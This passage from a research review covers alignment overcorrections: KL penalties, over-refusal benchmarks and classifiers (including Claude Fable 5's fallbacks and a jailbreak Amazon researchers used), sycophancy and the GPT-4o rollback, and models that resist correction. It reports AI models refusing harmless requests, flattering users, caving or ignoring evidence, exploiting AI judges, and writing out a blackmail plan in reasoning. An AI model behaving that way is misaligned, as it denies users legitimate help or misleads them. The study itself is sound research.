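Earlier conclusions about "the KL penalty" should therefore be read carefully. An experiment that put K1 in the loss and found no benefit tested only noise. A comparison that used GRPO's standard code, as Hong and colleagues' probably did, tested a forward penalty on each token. Comparisons between forward and reverse KL could have the same problem if the "reverse" version used that code. GRPO's forward penalty also differs from Li and colleagues'. GRPO's uses text sampled from the policy, which contains little information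 about solutions that the policy has almost stopped writing, whereas Li and colleagues' trains on text from the reference model.

### Recent practice

Developers of open models disagree about whether to use the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo omitted it, while Kimi's developers kept it to make training stable. Huang and colleagues find little consensus among open training recipes even on basic choices such as which objective to optimize. They note that DeepSeek's recipes and a method called ProRL reset the reference model during training. They conclude that the method used to train the Kimi models has a similar effect, because it ties each update to a recent copy of the policy.

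Researchers have mostly kept the penalty when the reward comes from a learned model of people's preferences, and the results with AI judges suggest that this is sensible. The choice is harder in training runs that mix exact checks with AI judges, as many now do, because a single $\beta$ may slow learning on the math problems and still be too weak to stop the policy from exploiting the judge. Hong and colleagues already vary the penalty according to each problem's difficulty. A natural next step would be to vary it by how easily a policy could exploit each reward.

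## Refusal training and over-refusal

In refusal training, developers show a model harmful requests, such as one for working malware, and reward it for declining. This usually works, with exceptions such as the DPO runs that left two models refusing less often. But the trained models also decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. Over-refusal is probably the clearest overcorrection in alignment, because the same training produces both the fix and the opposite error.

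### From evasive assistants to Llama 2

In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic described an assistant trained with RLHF to be both helpful and harmless. A follow-up paper that December, *Constitutional AI*, acknowledged that this assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributed this to the training labels, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts.

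Constitutional AI was partly meant to produce an assistant that would explain its objection to a request instead of dodging it. It replaced human labels about harmfulness with a model's judgments, guided by a short list of written principles. First, a model answered harmful prompts, criticized its answers using a principle and rewrote them, and the developers fine-tuned it on the rewrites. A model then compared pairs of responses against the principles, and the developers used those comparisons for the harmlessness part of the reward. Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than the earlier one trained with human labels, at the same level of helpfulness. With too much training, though, the new assistant scolded users or added stock reassurances that they were valued and cared for.

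Over-refusal was still common in other companies' models. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and a month later Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts of ten types, with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The safe prompts contain words or themes often associated with danger. For example, one safe prompt asks where to buy a can of coke, while its unsafe counterpart asks where to buy a gram of coke. The largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. When the researchers removed Meta's default system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), full refusals fell to 14%. The instructions therefore caused much of the over-refusal, which supports Lambert's caution about blaming training alone.

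XSTest is small because people wrote its prompts by hand. Cui, Chiang and colleagues used language models to generate 80,000 borderline prompts in ten categories for *OR-Bench* (2024), along with a harder subset and a set of truly toxic prompts. Across 32 models, those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9 (identical rankings would give 1). Developers seemed mostly to be picking different points on one curve of the best attainable trade-offs between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

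### How harmless words become refusal triggers

Most of the content of a harmful request is harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. Only the fakery is harmful, but the training example pairs the whole request with a refusal. The model therefore learns to associate refusing with the harmless parts too, such as making a video, endorsing a product or writing "Can you help me". The paper calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

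To test this explanation, the researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt. For example, a prompt about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. GPT-4o also wrote three more versions of each prompt, each less like the original than the last. The researchers then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 already modified not to refuse, so almost all of its later refusals must have come from the new training.

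Before this fine-tuning, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up prompts. After fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone, it refused all the cleaned-up prompts and 96% of the loosest versions, such as a general question about safely obtaining documents from an office. Adding harmless examples, weighted four times as heavily as the harmful ones, lowered these rates to 71% and 45%. The gap between the two rates suggests that similarity to the harmful training prompts matters. In a separate test on Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model refused also had internal representations closer to the triggers than those of the requests it answered, though this is only a correlation.

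### Adding contrasting safe prompts

An obvious fix is to add harmless prompts with helpful answers to the training data. XSTest's pairs suggest that these prompts should closely resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues tested how much this resemblance matters by comparing about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset with 248 prompts made from the refusal triggers. The table gives the results for the modified Llama 3.

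| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With trigger prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Grade-school math problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99% | 5% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench prompts not refused | 86% | 1.4% | 8% |

The matched prompts worked far better with about a ninetieth as much data. The Alpaca result is more extreme than anything in ordinary practice, since a commercial developer would surely notice a model that refuses to do arithmetic. Still, it shows that even a large amount of unrelated helpful data can have little effect.

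The repair let more harmful requests through. In the fine-tuning experiment, the share of SORRY-Bench prompts that the model did not refuse rose from 1.4% to 8%. With reinforcement learning, it rose from 8% to 25%, while refusals of the hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 98% to 57%. When the researchers used looser versions of the trigger prompts, the model refused more than half of ordinary chat requests but let through only about 4% of harmful ones. Developers can therefore choose how closely the safe prompts match the harmful ones, but reducing needless refusals still means letting more harmful requests through. The exact rates depend on a crude measure, since the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

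### Reasoning before answering

A model that reasons before it answers may be able to work out what a request is for. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to recall written safety rules and reason about how they apply. They reported both fewer harmful answers and less over-refusal. The method requires extra computation for every answer, and its gains depend on the reasoning actually affecting the decision.

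Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, conclude that models' reasoning often acts as a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and scored both the reasoning and the answer for harmfulness. In most cases the reasoning stayed harmless throughout, and when it did turn harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. Their conclusion seems plausible, but every prompt in the test was harmful, so the results are only indirect evidence about how the models handle ambiguous requests.

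### Safe completions

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it switched from refusal training to safe-completion training. Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. That works badly for a question about how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, which could come from a display technician or from someone building a bomb. Safe-completion training, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, is based on whether the response is safe instead of whether the request is acceptable.

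The reward is roughly a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. In an invented example where both scores run from 0 to 1, a full answer with dangerous details scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles, leaves out the dangerous details and refers the user to professional guidance might get 0.7. The reward therefore favors this partial answer over the bare refusal, which refusal training would treat as the correct response to a flagged request.

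OpenAI reported that the new model was more helpful than the refusal-trained o3 on questions of this kind and that its remaining unsafe answers were less severe. The method needs a better judge, however, because deciding how much detail about fireworks is too much takes more expertise than recognizing a refusal. Training will reinforce the judge's mistakes, whether they are too strict or too lenient. A patient user could also combine several individually safe answers into something unsafe.

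### Competing rewards

Kim and Kumar tried to make the reasoning matter by rewarding it separately from the final answer. On a harmful prompt, the reward increases with how harmful the reasoning is, up to a cap, and with how safe the final answer is. On a harmless prompt, the reward is for helpfulness. They hoped that a model that has explored what a harmful answer would involve can better tell whether a request calls for one.

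Their first version added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response. The answers quickly became about as safe as they could get, and the policy could then increase its reward only by making its reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers there less helpful, so a method meant to reduce over-refusal was making it worse. When the researchers skipped responses whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning instead became less harmful during training. They got the behavior they wanted only when they gave the reasoning and the answer separate rewards.

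The resulting model, SEAR, has 1.5 billion parameters. It got a combined score of 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained on answer safety alone and 0.909 for TARS-7B, an earlier model almost five times its size. With $d$ as the share of attacks resisted and $c$ as the share of harmless prompts answered, the combined score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2 + c^2}{2}}.$$

A model can do badly on one of the formula's two measures and still get a fairly high score. One that refused everything would have $d = 1$ and $c = 0$ and still score 0.71, so a lead of a few hundredths isn't much evidence that over-refusal in particular improved. SEAR also resisted a more direct attack somewhat better than the model trained on answer safety alone. When the researchers replaced the start of the models' reasoning with harmful text, SEAR's answers had an average safety score of 0.90 on one set of prompts, compared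 with 0.87 for the other model.

The drawback of SEAR is that it can move harmful output from the answer to the reasoning, because by design the model writes out harmful plans before declining to share them. In one published example, the model starts working through the steps of a blackmail scheme in its reasoning. Anyone running an open model can read its reasoning, so they may get part of what the refusal withholds.

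### Whether the trade-off curve has moved

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models in May 2026 and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. Two years earlier, OR-Bench had reported a correlation of nearly 0.9 between safety and over-refusal. The table shows some of Al Hasan and Biswas's results on OR-Bench prompts.

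| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The audit includes some models that are bad at both tasks, like Airavata, and some that are good at both, like Qwen, and these pull the correlation toward zero. A developer adjusting a single model can still face a trade-off, even if the differences between models mostly reflect how well each one distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

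The trade-off between over-refusal and harmful compliance can improve, since Qwen-2.5-7B made fewer errors of both kinds than Llama-3-8B, a model of about the same size. But the newer Llama models did not improve on it. On prompts about minority groups, over-refusal rose from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. The models in the audit are fairly old, so it can't show how the leading models of 2026 perform. Its two AI judges largely agreed about what counts as a refusal, but they agreed much less about which answers were harmful.

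Some of the audit's details fit the idea of refusal triggers. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. Hateful prompts in safety data often name the same groups, so the names may have become triggers. Protection against hateful prompts was also uneven, and was much weaker for attacks on people with disabilities.

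Newer models still show the trade-off in some areas. In tests of cybersecurity-related coding requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Users' complaints are weaker evidence. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, describes asking for help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history. Claude refused, then complied with the same prompts in a new conversation. In a poll attached to the column, 36% of 168 readers called Claude too preachy and 39% had seen no problem. Anyone can vote in such a poll, but Grush's second attempt shows that testing each prompt only once can give misleading results about over-refusal.

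### False alarms from separate classifiers

Besides training a model to refuse, developers can run a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests and responses and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company warned that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests, and it deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model.

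On its own, the underlying model very rarely over-refused prompts related to Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, according to the company's system card for Fable 5. But soon after the launch, Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the system as a whole sent the question "What is protein?" to the older model. Within days, the question got a normal response. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the older model take over on roughly 8% of its benchmark tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Developers using the model's API got an outright refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

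Testing the model alone for over-refusal would have missed most of these false alarms, so in that sense the flaw had moved outside the model. But Anthropic measured the false alarms and announced them in advance, which makes them closer to an accepted tradeoff than to an unnoticed failure. A fallback is also milder than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model.

False positives then rose and fell as Anthropic dealt with other problems. Fable 5 had launched with extra hidden safeguards against some uses in developing frontier language models. After criticism, Anthropic apologized and made them visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users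 might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

The next change was a response to a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that researchers at Amazon had used to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12, the US government responded to their finding with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the new classifier that the company trained before restoring access on July 1, within a month of the model's launch. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

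Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports that an update to the biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks to another model by about 85%. The company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to review the changes, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. Fable 5 then answered most questions about symptoms and lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, by then Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests but did not publish a rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from better accuracy and how much from leniency.

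Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic, its cybersecurity safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. The company had given the new model a wider safety margin because it was better at hacking. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity and advises against using either model for professional biology research. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback.

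### Base rates

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. The share of flagged requests that are really harmful is

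$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 0.087,$$

or about 9%. The other 91% come from people who did nothing wrong.

Catching more of the harmful requests barely helps. Even if a classifier caught all 100, about 91% of its flags would be wrong. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. The base rate matters just as much. About half of the original classifier's flags would be correct if 1 request in 100 were harmful, but only about one flag in a thousand would be correct if 1 request in 100,000 were harmful.

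*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after responding. On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were potentially harmful, about 7% of the system's flags would be correct at these rates. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes.

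The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Claude's self-assessments include a priority score for human review, so a false alarm may take up a reviewer's time without the user noticing. The classifiers that guard Fable 5 act during the conversation, so their false alarms affect users.

### The case for accepting false alarms

Developers can accept a classifier whose flags are usually wrong if a missed request could do enough damage. In the example above, the classifier stops 95 harmful requests and raises 999 false alarms, or about 10.5 for each harmful request stopped. Blocking is worthwhile if stopping one harmful request prevents more than 10.5 times the harm that one false alarm causes. That probably isn't true of a request for an insulting poem, but for real help with a biological weapon, the ratio could be in the millions.

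Anthropic makes this argument for biology. The company's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help, and people with bad intentions can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Ordinary research can also closely resemble dangerous work. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also compares its broad classifier with delaying Fable 5 by weeks or months, which would have denied the model to everyone.

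False alarms can also help protect against jailbreaks. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier's boundary. If the margin is wide, a jailbreak like this reaches only the harmless material inside it, and the dangerous material stays out of reach.

This argument is good where the harm is extreme and the model adds something people can't get elsewhere, but weaker where they can. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Blocking the technique in Fable 5 therefore prevented little harm directly, and it caused false alarms for programmers fixing ordinary bugs. Weighing a block also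 means counting the good that blocked users would have done. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost everything in biology and medicine, the field where it believes AI's greatest opportunity lies.

Verifying who is asking can reduce the conflict between blocking harmful requests and helping legitimate users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Verification should make harmful requests rarer. If only 1 in 100,000 requests from approved laboratories is harmful, nearly every flag would be a false alarm, and relaxing the classifier would add little harm on average. But an impostor who passes verification would also get the model's full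 help.

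## Sycophancy and the corrections for it

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. It is nearly the opposite of over-refusal, because the model goes along with users when it should object. A sycophantic model might adopt a wrong answer the user suggests, or drop a right one because the user asks "Are you sure?"

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes agreement with false claims from exaggerated praise. In another form, social sycophancy, a model protects the user's self-image. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 11 models in which, in 48% of cases, the models sided with whichever party to a moral conflict the user was.

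Agreement is fine when the user is right, and so is kindness to someone who is upset. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) therefore sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, the response shifts toward it, and the response gets worse as a result. A developer who penalizes agreement without checking the third condition will also discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right.

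### How preference training rewards agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that some of the people who compare responses prefer answers that match their own views, so the reward model learns to score agreement higher and the policy learns to agree.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Suppose two responses are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters pick the agreeing one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing response scores $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$ points higher. If the reference model writes each response half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 7.4$, so it agrees about 88% of the time.

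The early evidence came from a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues, who studied preference data that Anthropic had released. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, they found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) developed the theory and found in experiments that a learned reward's bias toward agreement predicts which way the policy shifts.

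### Evidence for an earlier origin

In November 2026, Yang, Zehr and colleagues challenged this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three open models whose developers had published a checkpoint from every stage of training, using one benchmark each for caving to rebuttals, echoing opinions and social sycophancy. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training.

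The table shows how often each model took the user's side on questions of opinion with two possible answers.

| Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

OLMo's largest increase came after preference training, in a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which contains no human preferences at all.

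This is good evidence that developers can't prevent sycophancy by fixing the preference stage alone. It is weaker evidence that preferences don't contribute to sycophancy. OpenAI describes its fine-tuning data as responses written by humans or existing models, and a preference-trained model can pass its habits on to the next model through the examples it writes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports such a transfer through DPO, even when the training data had nothing to do with sycophancy. The three models are also small, and their developers did not train them on ratings from the users they were talking to, which OpenAI did in 2025.

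### The GPT-4o update

An invented example shows how the click-based reward signal that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in April 2025 could have outweighed the older one. Suppose an honest correction scores 0.3 points higher than a flattering answer on the older signal, but 0.5 points lower on the click-based signal. If the click-based signal gets 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall by $0.8 \times 0.3 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.14$ points. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.10. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy flatters the user 20% of the time under the first weighting and 73% under the second. Only the weights differ between the two cases, and each signal could look useful when tested separately.

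OpenAI checked the update in three ways before release. Its offline evaluations, which score responses to a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

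The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem because they measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback the update had just started to reward. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up clicks by flattering users would do well on such a test. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on what users liked in the moment.

Two days after finishing the rollout, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. The next day it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let personality problems block a launch.

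### GPT-5 and the complaints about its tone

GPT-5 followed in August, and this time OpenAI trained against sycophancy directly. It scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The table gives OpenAI's measurements at each step.

| Date (2025) | Change | OpenAI's measurement of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
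| April | GPT-4o update | None before release |
| August 7 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | Offline score falls from 0.145 to 0.052 (0.040 for the reasoning model); prevalence in live use falls 69% for free users and 75% for paid users |
| Mid-August | Warmer tone for GPT-5 | "No rise", without figures |

The baseline of 0.145 is for the latest version of GPT-4o, not the one OpenAI withdrew in April, so the restored model was still somewhat sycophantic. The drop from that baseline is large, and the live measurement makes it more convincing, though OpenAI called that measurement preliminary.

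Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that training against sycophancy people can recognize may teach a model to flatter them without their noticing. He granted that subtler flattery was a large improvement in the short term. If he is right about the longer term, training has shifted the flattery into forms that the sycophancy score doesn't measure. OpenAI's figures can't rule this out, because a model trained on a sycophancy score may also learn what the score misses.

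OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, and many users were unhappy with the new model, which they found cold and its answers short. Just over 24 hours after announcing that GPT-5 would replace its earlier models, OpenAI said it would bring GPT-4o back, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. About a week after the launch, the company also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". In a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, it promised small touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

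Whether those touches count as flattery depends on the test. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measures praise against what the situation deserves, and gives the example of a model congratulating an engineer on simple arithmetic. By that standard, "Good question" is sycophantic only when the question is ordinary.

The complaints are only weak evidence of overcorrection. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and some people were upset at losing a model they were used to. A formal tone is also a much milder fault than disputing true statements. But the episode shows that the pressure behind the original sycophancy was still there. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, had evaluators compare the two models and described GPT-4o as "a sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as "a polite professional". The evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o.

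OpenAI updated the default model again on October 3, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares this version with the one from August 15 and adds a test for emotional reliance on the model. The GPT-4o account had mentioned this problem, but at that time OpenAI did not test for it before release.

### Training a model to be warmer

OpenAI's statement that a warmer GPT-5 was no more sycophantic assumes that a developer can change a model's tone without changing its judgment. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this assumption in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026.

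Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses. They tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

| Question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
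|---|---|
| Plain question | 7.4 |
| The user also expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| The user also states a false belief | 11 |
| The user also states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of plain questions wrong, depending on the task, so an average increase of 7.4 points is substantial. The abstract of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the harder conditions. One sample answer in the preprint tells a user how glad the model is to be asked, then says that many vegetarian foods in shops can contain hidden meat.

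Several controls point to warmth as the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and math, apart from Llama-8b on one of them, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their responses were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The most useful control was to fine-tune models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models had error rates from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the increase in errors. System prompts asking for warmth had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

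The training used no preference data, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that sycophancy can arise during supervised fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models learned to associate warmth with avoiding contradiction because the two often go together in human writing.

Warmth and accuracy may still be separable. The researchers trained for warmth and did nothing to protect accuracy, and they say that other methods might not cause the same loss of accuracy. They suggest rewarding both together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, but they consider it an open question whether either would work. In its mid-August statement, OpenAI claimed that separation is possible, but it gave no figures and addressed sycophancy, not factual errors. The results on distinct forms of sycophancy give some reason for optimism,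 since a model that handles praise and false agreement separately might be able to keep one without the other. However, they don't show that a warm model can be as accurate as the original.

### Models that resist correction

The more serious overcorrection is a model that keeps its answer even when it is wrong. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested for this in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A good model should ignore pressure from the user but accept evidence. When a model's first answer was right, they had the user suggest a wrong one and ask whether the model was sure. When its first answer was wrong, they gave it a note containing the evidence for the right one.

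They used DPO to train each model either to resist pressure or to do both. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Questions | Trained to | Caves to pressure | Accepts evidence from a note | Accepts the same evidence from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (PopQA) | Resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Facts (PopQA) | Do both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| Claim checking (EX-FEVER) | Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
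| Claim checking (EX-FEVER) | Do both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Math (AQuA) | Resist pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Math (AQuA) | Do both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

On claim checking, the model became less sycophantic but much worse at learning from evidence. Across four models and four sets of questions, training against pressure reduced caving in 12 of 16 cases. In 9 of those 12, the model also became less willing to accept at least one form of evidence, though some of the losses were small. The other four cases all involved Qwen3-8B, which had been the most resistant to pressure but caved more after the training. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence helped, but it still failed to improve the two together in 7 of the 16 cases.

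Ma and colleagues found that many of the same components inside the model drive the two behaviors. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests this may be because models give too much weight to any claim in their context, whoever makes it. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models followed the outside source more often. If models cave mostly because they are easy to persuade in general, a blunt correction will make them harder to persuade of anything.

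Fixes applied without training can have the same side effect. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal state to change its behavior. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered Llama-3-8B away from agreement and tested it on both sides of each topic. The model's agreement fell by 89% on topics where it had agreed with either side, such as cats versus dogs, and by 14% on well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round. The steering mostly reduced sycophantic agreement, but a test that included only false statements would have missed the drop in agreement with facts.

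Instructions against sycophancy can make a model too hesitant instead of too stubborn. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) added such an instruction to prompts in which the user held a false belief. The instruction reduced some errors by up to 6.5 points, but with reasoning turned off, DeepSeek and Doubao replaced about a fifth of their correct answers with expressions of uncertainty.

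Some of this apparent conflict comes from how researchers run the tests. *FIGS* (2026) introduces a test meant not to penalize empathy. It also reviewed 40 responses that an existing benchmark had flagged as sycophantic and judged 9 of them to be valid corrections. Training against such a benchmark would teach a model to reject some corrections it should accept.

The length of the reply matters too. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked models multiple-choice questions, objected to every answer without giving a reason, and counted both errors and repairs. If $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, $k$ the share of those that the model abandons, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it corrects, the objection changes accuracy by

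$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k.$$

Qwen3-4B got 66% of its first answers right. When users objected and replies could run to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, which raised accuracy by $0.34 \times 0.432 - 0.66 \times 0.136 \approx 0.057$, or 5.7 points. With a 96-token limit, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and accuracy fell slightly. A benchmark that cuts replies short and counts only the abandoned answers would make this model look worse for revising its answers after objections, even though revising raised its accuracy with longer replies.

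Steering made Qwen3-4B stop giving in altogether, but it also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5% and left accuracy unchanged. That test allowed no reasoning before the second answer, and Lee argues that the trade-off is partly an artifact of such limits. This may not explain Ma and colleagues' results, since their models were given the evidence and still rejected it. Both studies used small models, so neither shows that the leading assistants have become too stubborn.

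Lee also tried steering only when the first answer was probably right. This would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.9 points with perfect knowledge of which answers were right, but it added at most 0.4 points with an estimate based on the model's own signals. A model must distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones to reliably stand firm on only the right ones, and these models could make that distinction only some of the time.

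## Adversarial training and overfitting

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep a correct answer when an attacker alters the pixels, much as a language model can be trained to keep a correct answer when a user objects. It is the main defense against such attacks, and researchers have used it since 2014, longer than any other fix discussed so far. The flaw it targets is also easier to measure than sycophancy or over-refusal. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so researchers can count the classifier's mistakes. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, and robust error is the remaining share.

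### One-step and multi-step attacks

Adversarial training solves one problem nested inside another:

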